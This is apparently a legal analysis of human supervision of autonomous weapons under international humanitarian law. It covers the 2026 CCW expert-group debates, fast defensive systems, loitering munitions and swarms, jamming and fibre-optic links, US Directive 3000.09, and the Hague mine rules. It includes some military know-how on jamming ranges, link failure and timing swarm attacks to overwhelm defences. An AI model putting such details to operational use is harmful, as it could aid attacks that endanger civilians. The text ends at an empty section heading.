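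The chair also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group. If the munition may strike any troop carrier it finds on the road, the software selects which objects to attack, and the weapon fits the description. A formation that the attacker's personnel have identified is a "specific group of targets", and a weapon sent against it may not fit the description. A similar distinction makes artillery easier to defend than a searching munition. Even with a specific group, the vehicles might not be the same ones when the munition arrived.

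The chair summarised the outcome on human involvement at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and said the report specifies how people exercise that control and which measures are relevant. The transcript has "controlling human judgment", almost certainly a mishearing of "control and human judgment", the word order that Israel and the United Kingdom had favoured.

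The summary does not mention Ireland's language on the capacity to act throughout the operation, or the American measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, and it is too general to show whether either was kept. Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, that states had deleted important paragraphs, and that a few delegations had made changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Given that much redrafting, the American wording can safely be cited only as one government's proposal, not as something that 128 states accepted.

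In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia also welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It described human control as an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. A government can therefore endorse human control and still consider itself free to launch a munition that nobody supervises.

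### Turkey's reservations and the weight of the report

Turkey's delegate explained what its agreement to the report would mean, saying that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. In Turkey's view, these references should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey understood "must" in the report to reflect existing obligations, which apply to each state only to the extent that they already bind it.

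Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, did not want its acceptance of the report to be taken as acknowledging that the formulations reflect settled customary rules. It described the text as a technical reference and opposed using it as a step towards a binding instrument. These statements make it difficult to argue that the consensus made any part of the report legally binding on Turkey.

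However, they largely do not conflict with the supervision claim, which requires neither a new standard nor constant control. Turkey could accept that its army must supervise a munition near a crowded road when a link and a crew are available without contradicting anything it put on record, but it did not say that it accepted this.

The report is also a limited guide to what the treaty text means. An agreement between the parties to a treaty can help to settle its meaning, but the GGE consists of parties to the CCW, and the United States, Israel and Turkey are parties to the CCW but not to the protocol. The group had a mandate to formulate elements of a possible instrument. According to the United Nations transcript, France reminded the others on 3 September that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

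Individual governments' statements in the debate may be better evidence than the text they adopted, provided the statements describe existing law. Norway's did when it cited Article 57 as the basis for a duty to reassess. Belgium wanted to avoid a text that merely restated IHL, so its support for mandatory measures shows more about the rules it would like than about its view of current law. A single speech often combines descriptions of existing law with proposals for new rules. Sri Lanka, for example, spoke of existing principles that require continuous oversight, but also said that current law needed specific binding rules to complement it.

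The United States, which has the world's largest military budget and has resisted fixed standards for years, accepts that IHL may require feasible measures to monitor and intervene. This statement deserves more weight than the same view from a state with no such weapons because it limits the government's own freedom. But it does not commit the United States to accepting that these measures are required in any particular case. The United States could agree that intervention is sometimes necessary and still dispute every example by arguing that the link was unreliable or the crew had more important work.

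The record gives less support to the human-judgment claim. Denmark said that using an autonomous weapon always requires some form of human involvement, but conceded that IHL has no explicit rule requiring it. Israel denied that IHL requires a human determination in each use, and Australia refused wording that would make the measures of control compulsory in all circumstances. Even supporters of strong human control, such as Ireland, Norway and Pakistan, accepted that control need not be constant and direct, as did the ICRC. With so many governments on record against a uniform requirement, it would be hard to establish a customary rule, which needs both general practice and a belief that the practice is legally required.

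These refusals do less to weaken the claim that supervision is a feasible precaution, because a government that rejects human control as a separate rule is still bound by the rules on precautions. Israel, for example, proposed keeping an express reference to precautions in attack. Governments disagree about what those precautions involve once the munition is in flight. Those that spoke on 1 September offered principles and draft wording on this question, but no agreed examples.

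### The mandate until 2028

In September, Austria asked the CCW's review conference to start negotiating a protocol, arguing that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom sought a mandate with broad support, and China wanted a mutually acceptable one reached by consensus.

On 20 November, the conference decided that the expert group should continue drafting rules until 2028, but did not agree to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The group will recommend whether the document it drafts should be legally binding.

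Under the new mandate, Ireland and Norway can again seek explicit wording on the capacity to intervene, and the United States can again try to limit that wording to what is feasible. They might agree on a sentence that does both, since Norway has already said it is not asking for constant control and the United States has already offered monitoring and intervention. But if the group continues to decide by consensus, a single government that objects to any mention of supervision during flight can block the sentence.

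## Weapons in service: when attacks are too fast for a person to intervene

On 1 September 2026, Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that some attacks are over before a person could react. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate gave the hypothetical example of an autonomous air-defence system facing threats that arrive "in a matter of seconds", and thought it unlikely that a person could intervene meaningfully in that time.

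The example conflates the time a missile takes to arrive, which may be seconds, with the time the crew leaves the defensive system switched on, which may be hours. Someone who cannot stop a particular shot may still notice an airliner straying towards the ship and switch off the system before it fires. Norway answered Singapore directly by saying that the Irish wording did not require constant control.

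Singapore described its concern as one of technical feasibility, and whether it is justified depends on what the crews of fast weapons can do.

### Ship guns, vehicle protection and rocket defence

The best-known fast weapon is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used to protect ships since 1980. More than twenty other states have also adopted it. Sari notes that it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement.

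If a missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and a ship's gun can hit it only within the last 1.5 kilometres, the engagement lasts five seconds. A sailor who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and three to decide how to respond has no time left to act. But if the ship's radar picks up the missile 20 kilometres away, the crew has more than a minute before it arrives. That may be enough to compare the track with known air traffic and decide whether to hold fire.

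At that distance the crew will probably not see the missile. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) distinguished operators who see a target directly or on video from those who see only an abstract display, such as a radar screen showing its position and movement. A symbol moving fast towards the ship may be easy to interpret, but a slower one could be a drone or a light aircraft. Existing air-defence systems let supervisors vary how closely they control the weapon. For example, a crew could require approval for each shot in a busy strait, but let the weapon fire by itself, subject to a veto, once the crew expects an attack.

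The time is even shorter for active protection systems, which defend vehicles against rockets and grenades. The Israeli system Trophy uses radar to detect an incoming munition and fires small metal balls at it if the computer calculates that the munition will hit the vehicle. A grenade fired from 100 metres away at an average speed of 200 metres a second arrives in half a second, so nobody can veto Trophy's response.

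Crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole operation, such as a journey, according to a speaker quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of government representatives and independent experts. They can also switch off an active protection system when the surroundings make it dangerous to use. If the vehicle turns into a crowded market street, where the metal balls could hit bystanders, the commander can see the crowd and has time to decide. Switching the system off may not always be feasible in the legal sense, but that is because it exposes the crew to the next grenade, not because of the speed of the shot.

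The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) protects military bases with a land version of Phalanx. The United States developed it after its forces in Iraq identified the need in 2004. A rocket fired from four kilometres away at an average speed of 300 metres a second arrives in about 13 seconds. The system's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the gun may fire. The commander decides when to activate the system, oversees it while it runs and can stop it at any time.

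Participants at the 2016 meeting asked whether such fast weapons realistically left time for a person to intervene. A speaker answered that C-RAM operated only for limited times. This shows that people controlled how long the gun was able to fire, but not that anyone could stop a particular burst.

The speaker added that nobody had reported civilian harm from the system in the previous 11 years. It is hard to know how much the supervisors contributed to this record, because the flight data and the self-destructing rounds also protect civilians. Another speaker said that Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets with missiles, was almost 90% effective but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. A supervisor who knows which aircraft are due to pass could catch some of these errors before the system fires.

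### Supervising a shot and supervising an operation

A person supervising a single shot must recognise a mistake and stop the shot after the weapon has selected its target. Supervising the whole period of operation means deciding when to switch the weapon on, where it may fire, when it must hold fire and when to switch it off. Few of these decisions have to be made in less than a second. For instance, an airliner flying at 250 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover the last 25 kilometres to the zone in which a gun may fire, so a person who detects it at that distance has 100 seconds to make the gun hold fire.

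Supervising the period in which a weapon is active protects civilians only from dangers that someone can notice in advance. If the software suddenly mistakes a light aircraft for a missile, a crew that had not already noticed the aircraft will probably be too late to stop the attack. The crew also has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. The Patriot air-defence system mistakenly attacked friendly aircraft in 2003 even though it had a crew.

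The distinction helps explain how the ICRC can report that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, although many of these weapons fire faster than anyone can react. The ICRC gives ship guns and active protection systems as examples, and says they allow the user to "cancel or suspend an attack when necessary". That claim is easiest to reconcile with a half-second engagement if the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, as the ICRC believes. Switching Trophy off at the edge of the market then cancels an attack already under way. If the attack begins later, the duty to switch Trophy off has to come from the obligation to take constant care.

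This practice is strong evidence that people can supervise the operation of a very fast weapon. A navy that keeps a crew at the controls of its ship guns cannot easily argue that the gun's speed makes all supervision impracticable. Boulanin and colleagues went further than the ICRC and wrote that people directly supervise all existing autonomous weapons. That claim is too broad, since they acknowledge in the same study that nobody can supervise a landmine.

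The practice is much weaker evidence that the law requires supervision. Boulanin and colleagues found that armies want human control partly to protect their own personnel and help their operations succeed, and partly because control over weapons is central to the military ethos. A state that keeps a crew at the console for these reasons does not show that it believes it has a legal duty to do so, and a rule of customary law requires that belief. The ICRC sees the practice as one way armies already make it easier to comply with IHL, which may be true whatever their motives.

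Generalising from a few systems is also risky. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who presented C-RAM at the 2016 meeting, warned that a function important to C-RAM would not necessarily be important to every weapon with some autonomy. Some munitions may not need a stop button like the one on a C-RAM console, and operators of other weapons may have more than the few seconds available to C-RAM operators.

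### From incoming missiles to long searches

The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for an earlier round of the Geneva talks, noted that IHL treats offensive and defensive attacks alike. Whether an army can argue that an attack is too fast for a person to intervene therefore depends on how much time people have, not on whether the weapon is offensive or defensive.

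Operators usually have far more time to intervene when a weapon searches for targets. In 2016 the ICRC reported that the Hero 30, a small loitering munition, could fly for 30 minutes, and the larger TARES for four hours. At that time both needed a person to select and attack targets, so their designers evidently thought a person could take part in each strike. Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition, finds its own targets and can search for two and a half hours.

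| Weapon | Time for one engagement | Time the weapon may stay active |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 5 seconds, for the hypothetical missile | Until the crew switches it off |
| Trophy | Half a second, for the hypothetical grenade | Often a whole journey |
| C-RAM | At most 13 seconds, for the hypothetical rocket | Limited periods chosen by the commander |
| Harpy | The length of its dive, which begins once it confirms a radar | Up to 2.5 hours of searching |

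Harpy's final seconds may leave a person as little time to intervene as a ship's gun does, but the search beforehand leaves more. If refugees set up camp beside a radar station an hour after launch, an army watching the area would have time to notice them and act, provided it could still contact the munition. The speed of the final attack would not excuse a failure to monitor the area during the search.

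The ICRC also listed the constraints that seem to keep defensive weapons under effective control. The weapons perform a single task, they fire mainly at objects and vehicles, and people limit the area and time in which they operate and have procedures for switching them off. A munition that circles over a road for forty minutes in search of troop carriers may meet the first two constraints. But it covers more ground, and the traffic below keeps changing, so protecting civilians depends more on the ability to intervene.

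Boulanin and colleagues suggested that, if the enemy is not interfering, a weapon may need less supervision while it travels to the target area than while it is armed and searching. If a munition spends an hour in the air but only the last forty minutes over the road, the army could assign its operator to something else for the first twenty. Operators are meant to supervise most loitering munitions, using either the munition's own sensors and communications or a separate surveillance system. With a separate system, one drone overhead may be able to watch the road for several munitions.

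According to the same study, a weapon used only against objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings make it sufficiently certain that protected people and objects are not at risk. A five-minute search of a fenced depot may meet that standard because of the fence and the short duration, whether the munition is fast or slow.

### Swarms and large simultaneous attacks

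Supervision becomes harder when many weapons operate at once, even if each of them is slow. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robotic vehicles safely:

*N*<sub>people</sub> = *N*<sub>vehicles</sub> + *N*<sub>payloads</sub> + 1

The formula calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. If an army sends 40 munitions over the road, and each counts as one vehicle with one payload, that makes 81 people, which few commanders could spare. The figure is probably too high for operators who only have to stop mistaken strikes, but it is a reason not to assume that one person can watch a whole swarm.

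The timing of the strikes may matter more than the number of munitions. Suppose that each of the 40 munitions selects a vehicle once every 20 minutes on average, alerts the operator and waits 15 seconds before striking, which is how long the operator needs to check the image. If the alerts are evenly spread, one operator receives two a minute and is busy half the time. If all 40 munitions find the same convoy at the same moment, the operator can check only one vehicle before the others are hit. One person would need ten minutes to check them all, so checking them within the 15 seconds would take 40 people.

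The attacker could give one operator time to check every vehicle by sending the munitions in ten groups of four, a minute apart, if the munitions in each group attacked one at a time. The attack would then take ten minutes instead of one. The delay might not matter if the targets were carriers parked in a depot, but it could be disastrous against a target with good air defences, because the defenders might be able to shoot down four munitions at a time but not 40 at once. Large simultaneous attacks are often meant to overwhelm the defences, so an army may have a serious military reason for making its munitions arrive together.

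If 30 missiles approach a ship within a minute, the crew has an average of two seconds for each. Boulanin and colleagues recognised that people cannot supervise properly in this situation, and concluded that stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to make up for it. A navy could declare an exclusion zone, warn civilian aircraft by radio and restrict the guns to objects that fly as fast as a missile. Switching off all the guns to protect an airliner could lead to the loss of the ship, but the crew might be able to hold fire only in the direction where it has seen the airliner.

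The same reasoning could apply to an attacking swarm. If nobody can check 40 strikes in 15 seconds, the army can send the swarm against a base that no civilians use, or confine it to targets that hardly resemble anything civilian. Even with these measures, an operator watching the approach could still call off the whole swarm if a civilian convoy stopped at the base.

Some swarms raise a more basic problem than operator workload. The ICRC observes that the interactions among a complex swarm's members may produce emergent behavior, so a commander can predict the results only as probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such swarms, when based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. If that is correct, IHL forbids them, and an army cannot justify their use by arguing that nobody could have supervised them.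 Other lawyers may be more willing to accept probabilistic predictions, since commanders cannot predict the exact effects of an artillery barrage either.

### When the attacker chooses the speed

A ship's crew cannot control how fast an enemy missile approaches, but an army that sends out munitions to search for targets largely decides how quickly they strike. It can buy munitions that pause before diving, switch the pause on and spread out the launches. As the ICRC argues, speed that the attacker has chosen does not in itself excuse a lack of human supervision. Otherwise an army could escape its duty to take feasible precautions simply by making its weapons faster.

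When a munition is circling over a road, the army loses very little by giving the operator 15 seconds to check a target before the strike. A troop carrier travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time, and a munition that has been circling for half an hour can probably follow it that far. The pause gives the operator a chance to notice signs that a truck is civilian, such as a load of mattresses. The army would need a particular reason to strike at once, such as a tunnel 100 metres ahead of the vehicle.

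Some targets can be attacked only for a short time. Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the radar it is chasing stops transmitting, according to Sari. If an enemy crew switched its radar on for only 20 seconds at a time, a 15-second pause to let a person intervene would leave Harpy five seconds to reach it, and most attacks would fail. The surviving radar could then guide missiles towards any of the attacker's aircraft following behind, putting their pilots at risk.

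The law takes that risk into account. Sari cites New Zealand's military manual, which tells commanders to consider the risk to their own force, the reconnaissance available and the quality of the information they already have when deciding whether they have done enough to verify a target. Norway's manual also mentions the need to protect one's own forces. The safety of those forces does not automatically outweigh the danger to civilians, but a commander who omits the pause to protect the pilots has a much better case than one who omits it to save 15 seconds on an open road.

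However, this argument applies only to the pause, not to all supervision, because an operator who can only veto a strike does not delay it. The army could remove the pause and still have someone watch the area around the radar during the two-and-a-half-hour search, ready to call the munition away if civilians gathered there. The operator would miss some mistakes that a pause would have caught, but could still act on any danger that developed slowly.

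An army has to justify each omitted check separately. The need to hit a radar within 20 seconds may explain why nobody checked the final selection, but not why nobody looked at the area during the previous hour. An army that releases 40 munitions together near a town may be right that nobody could have checked them all, but it still needs a military reason for having them all strike in the same minute.

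## Weapons in service: when the link to the operator fails

An army may assign an operator to watch the munition for all forty minutes and still lose contact with it after ten. This risk is probably the best practical objection to a duty to supervise. An operator who cannot reach the weapon cannot protect anyone, and a weapon that will not strike without an operator is useless whenever the enemy can cut the link. The objection is strongest when the link fails without warning, and weaker when the army expected the failure, because someone could have decided before launch what the munition would do next.

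### Why links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the munition receives on. It does not have to be powerful, because it is usually much closer to the munition than the operator is. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator's antenna is 20 kilometres from the munition and an equally powerful jammer is 2 kilometres away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the link still tends to get worse as the munition approaches the troops it is meant to attack.

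Commands and video do not always fail together. A jammer beside the road mainly interferes with the commands, because the munition's receiver is close to it. The video goes to a receiver near the operator, much farther from the jammer. The operator may therefore see the mattresses on the trucks but be unable to respond. Customary Rule 19 would probably excuse that operator, who has done everything feasible, but not necessarily the planners, if they knew about the jammer and had a better munition available.

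Distance and terrain can cut a link even without enemy interference. Most of these radios need a roughly straight path to the munition. Over flat ground, an antenna four metres high can reach a munition flying at 400 metres from about 90 kilometres away, but only from about 30 kilometres once the munition has dived to 25 metres. Hills and buildings shorten the range further. A link that worked throughout the search may therefore fail during the dive, when the operator has the clearest view of the target. A second drone circling higher up can relay the signal, if one is available.

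Seawater absorbs radio waves, so ordinary radio hardly works under water. Sound travels much farther, but at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive and the reply takes another ten. Sound also carries too little data for live video.

A force may also choose not to use a working link, because transmitting can reveal the operator's position. Two receivers a few kilometres apart can each measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. Artillery may follow within minutes, so operators have good reason to transmit as little as possible. Vetoing strikes takes very little transmission, because the munition sends the video and the operator sends a command only to stop a mistake. The operator has to transmit much more if the munition is set to hold its fire whenever it loses contact, because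 it must keep receiving signals to confirm that the link still works. That setting is safer for civilians but more dangerous for the crew, unless the army can put the antenna some distance away.

### Jamming and fibre-optic cables in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides fly large numbers of small armed drones that pilots steer by live video, and each side heavily jams the other's. One response has been software for the last stage of flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear, and the drone steers itself into that vehicle even if the link then drops. The software is also meant to help less skilled pilots hit moving vehicles and to cope with the loss of signal near the ground.

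A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used by the ICRC. Once the link fails, the pilot cannot call the drone off, but the pilot looked at that vehicle a few seconds earlier. An autonomous munition over a road may lose contact before anyone has looked at the vehicle it will strike. The use of homing software therefore supports only the conclusion that jamming can justify a few seconds of flight without an operator after a person has picked the target. It does not show that jamming forces an army to let weapons pick their own targets.

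The other response was to replace the radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass fibre as it flies, and commands and video travel through the fibre as light. Radio jammers cannot disrupt this link, and it emits no radio signal for the enemy to locate. But the drone can fly no farther than its fibre reaches, the spool's weight reduces the explosives it can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. The drone is also poorly suited to circling for forty minutes. However, crews have landed such drones beside roads to wait for vehicles, which is close to what the commander in the example wants to do.

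Armies adopted fibre-optic cable to hit more targets, so its use is no evidence that they believed the law required a link, but it is good evidence that supervision can be feasible despite jamming. An army that has fibre-optic drones can't argue that jamming makes supervision impossible on the road, though it may still argue that it has too few drones or that the road is out of their range.

### What a foreseeable loss requires before launch

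If the commander expects to lose contact ten minutes into a forty-minute flight, the commander is planning thirty minutes of unsupervised flight. Article 57 applies to the whole flight, so the commander cannot count on the operator to catch mistakes in those thirty minutes.

At a minimum, the commander has to know what the munition does when it loses contact. The ICRC holds that users must understand how an autonomous weapon reacts to deception, countermeasures and other enemy defences. Users of precision-guided bombs, it notes by comparison, need to know whether satellite signals or a laser guide them, because satellite guidance is vulnerable to false signals and laser guidance to smoke. In its view, using an autonomous weapon without being able to anticipate its effects is "tantamount to blind firing", and therefore indiscriminate. By this reasoning, a commander who sends a munition towards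 a known jammer without asking what the munition does when jammed may break the law even if no civilian comes near the road.

Suppose the commander asks and learns that the munition will keep searching after losing contact. If letting it strike without an operator for thirty minutes would be indiscriminate, or would be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, the commander may not launch it with that setting. Feasibility is irrelevant, as it is for any indiscriminate or disproportionate attack. The army must either set the munition not to strike when it loses contact or use something else.

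Even if the unsupervised part would be lawful in itself, the commander must still take feasible precautions. The most obvious is to choose another weapon, such as a fibre-optic drone or a munition with a better radio. Another is to attack at a different time or place. An army could wait until the jammer moves, or attack the carriers on a stretch of road it does not reach. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate in Geneva supported adding "adjust" to the text on limiting a weapon's effects because the right measure is sometimes to change an attack's time or location rather than restrict its duration or area.

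A shorter search also helps. If civilian vehicles turn onto an empty road at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one will arrive within thirty minutes is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%. Within five minutes it is about 8%. A smaller search area has much the same effect if it leaves out the junctions where such vehicles join. China's delegate, however, found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope in the chair's draft "quite limiting" and proposed keeping only the types of targets, arguing that armies can comply with IHL in different ways in different battles. That may be a reason not to set one limit for every weapon, but it does not excuse a commander who could easily have shortened this particular search.

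The army can also decide what the munition does after it loses contact, and it has options between letting it strike freely and not letting it strike at all. Suppose the operator could see three kilometres of road beyond each end of the search area, and that road was empty when the picture was lost. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs three minutes to cover that distance, so the operator's last look still offers some protection for those three minutes, although a vehicle could come out of a side road or a farmyard.

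| Setting if the link fails after ten minutes | Danger to civilian vehicles | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for the full forty minutes | Thirty minutes of unsupervised strikes | None |
| Keep searching for three minutes, then hold fire | Mainly vehicles from side roads | Later targets, unless contact returns |
| Hold fire until contact returns | No strikes while out of contact | All targets found in the gap |
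| Deactivate at once | Only from the falling munition | Those targets and the munition |

Armies have a serious objection to holding fire. If the enemy learns that the munitions stop attacking when they lose contact, a cheap jammer will protect a whole column of troop carriers. The column will then reach the front and inflict casualties on the attacker's own soldiers. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations like this one, which could justify continuing to strike where civilians are unlikely to be present. The objection is much less convincing beside a town that people are fleeing. The attacker may also be able to destroy the jammer first, since it reveals its position whenever it transmits.

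An army sometimes has no reason to expect that it will lose contact with a weapon, as when a jammer arrives after launch or a radio breaks. A commander is not at fault under Article 57 for failing to foresee this. But everyone who uses radio knows that it can fail, so an army that never chose a setting for lost contact can't explain the omission by saying that the particular failure was a surprise.

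### What American policy says about lost contact

The United States has had a written rule on lost contact in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, but the 2023 text of the directive may no longer apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the most recent update to January 2023. But according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, the US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks to American troops and allies from a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego 2026). In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions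 Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

The original 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* contained an explicit clause on "degraded or lost communications". It covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Such weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and engineers had to design them not to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. An armed drone that lost contact could therefore finish attacking the carrier its operator had picked, but could not choose another target.

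The clause was mainly a safeguard against a weapon becoming autonomous because its radio had failed. It did not apply to weapons that were autonomous from the start. If a commander launched a munition to find its own targets, losing the link did not make it any more autonomous. The clause was also not an absolute ban, since the directive let three senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its standard policies.

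The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) no longer contains the clause. The practical change may be small, because under the newer text a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction about what the drone must do, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

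The newer version has a more general rule that weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. A munition without a link cannot obtain that input, so it would have to stop. However, losing contact does not itself trigger the rule, which applies only when the munition exceeds its limits. If the commander has allowed forty minutes and the link fails after ten, the munition may apparently keep searching for another thirty.

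The limits still have some value for a weapon that nobody can reach. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concluded in *NOTEWORTHY*, his notes on the new text, that the department could not field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". That excludes a munition that flies until it happens to find something. But the limits set no maximum time or area, so the protection depends on how narrow the commander's intentions are.

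Scharre also pointed out a change that makes links more important. The older version exempted certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review if people were at the same site or on the same vehicle and could shut a malfunctioning weapon down by hand. The newer version extends the exemption to weapons that operators supervise over a network, and to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and ships. If the network fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

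The directive's definitions suggest that losing the link should not leave the weapon uncontrolled. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. These definitions seem to call for a second link, or for a weapon that stops by itself when its only link fails. The department could answer that it never promised to eliminate such failures, since the same glossary says that minimising them does not mean "never engaging targets".

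The 2023 directive is only domestic policy, but it treats jamming as normal. Tests must show that weapons work as anticipated against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", and a substantial change in the expected countermeasures can trigger a new senior review. A department with that policy could hardly claim that ordinary jamming was unforeseeable.

### Aborting without an operator

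If the link fails, a system on board the munition may still be able to stop the attack. Finland relied on this possibility when it opposed wording that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "all weapon systems have a point of no return", after which no person can abort the attack. This applies equally to direct human control of autonomous weapons, but the delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort the attack at any point of the authorised operation.

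Finland is right that software can act later than a person. Suppose an operator needs two seconds to recognise a mistake, the command takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to turn away. The operator can then prevent the strike only if the mistake is visible at least five seconds before impact. Software that recognises the mistake at once needs only two seconds. Even software cannot abort right up to impact, because a munition one metre from a truck can no longer turn away.

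The later check also uses a more detailed image. A truck appears ten times as wide to the camera from 100 metres away as it does from a kilometre, so software that first misidentified it as a troop carrier may correct the error during the dive. But a sharper image will not help if the target profile used in both checks takes no account of, for example, mattresses on a roof. An operator is more likely to catch a mistake that the designers did not anticipate, which is a reason to use both an operator and the later check where the link allows it.

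Finland's argument is a good reason not to require that someone be able to intervene until the moment of impact, but it does not justify leaving the munition unwatched while the operator can still intervene. If the link lasts until five seconds before impact, the operator has had almost the whole flight to notice the trucks.

China's delegate said that some small systems deactivate automatically once they are disconnected, and proposed that developers incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" in autonomous weapons "as needed". This safeguard only requires a weapon to detect that it has lost contact, which is technically far easier than recognising a civilian truck. Because China said such systems already exist, other armies would find it difficult to argue that the feature is impracticable for small weapons in general.

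Even so, the feature does not remove the need for an operator while the link is working, because a computer at the base can keep exchanging signals with the munition while nobody looks at the screen. The munition will then stay active and strike the trucks. A deactivated weapon may also cause harm where it comes down. A small drone that disarms itself and falls into a field may do little damage, but a larger one could crash through a roof or lie unexploded until a child finds it. China's phrase "as needed" also lets developers decide which weapons should have the feature.

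These limits lead fairly naturally to the ICRC's position that such technical features do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. A self-deactivation mechanism may be one of the required precautions, but Article 57 requires all feasible ones. If a second radio would have kept the operator in contact at little cost, the army cannot omit it just because the munition switches itself off. If no radio could have worked, the mechanism may be the best precaution available, but the commander must still judge whether it is enough for that road at that hour.

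### Mines that must become harmless

States faced a similar problem long before they had radio-controlled drones. A naval contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, military or civilian. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes had to become harmless if they missed their target. The convention did not require anyone to watch every mine.

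These rules required a weapon to become harmless because control over it had been lost. For the munition over the road, the rule on unanchored mines would resemble the setting that allows three more minutes of searching and then holds fire. The rule's one-hour limit would be far too long, because the munition flies for only forty minutes and a line of trucks can drive onto the road in one minute. The rule on anchored mines resembles a limit on the search area. A moored mine can stay dangerous without supervision because it stays where its user put it, and the munition might similarly have to disarm itself if it drifted away from its stretch of road.

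The convention also required belligerents using anchored mines to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If the mines were no longer under surveillance, the belligerents had to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. So states already expected surveillance to lapse sometimes, and they responded with other precautions instead of banning the mines outright. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate in Geneva supported keeping the draft's list of control measures partly because it had parallels going back to the Hague conventions and declarations of 1907.

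Article 6(3) of the CCW's 1996 Amended Protocol II uses a different test. To the extent feasible, mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery, other than anti-personnel mines, must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves, and must have a backup feature that deactivates them when they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. The United States proposed a rule on this model in Geneva. Because the test does not depend on contact with the operator, such a rule would let a munition keep searching after its link failed.

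The ICRC's similar formula for autonomous weapons that users cannot deactivate is stricter than the mine rule in one way. It omits "to the extent feasible", so designers would have to include both features, however difficult they were to build. But it has the same gap, because neither feature has to operate when contact is lost. A munition could have both and still strike the trucks in its fortieth minute. The ICRC tries to close this gap with other restrictions, mainly by confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

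The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that states have sometimes accepted weapons with no link to an operator. It exempts munitions from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to find and attack a single object and equipped with electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Nobody supervises these submunitions after release, but they usually search only the ground beneath them for a few seconds as they fall. A munition that loses contact after ten minutes and keeps searching for another thirty gives civilians far more time to enter the area, and a self-destruct timer set for the fortieth minute does not protect those who arrive before then.

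## Incidents and experiments: whether supervisors prevent mistaken attacks

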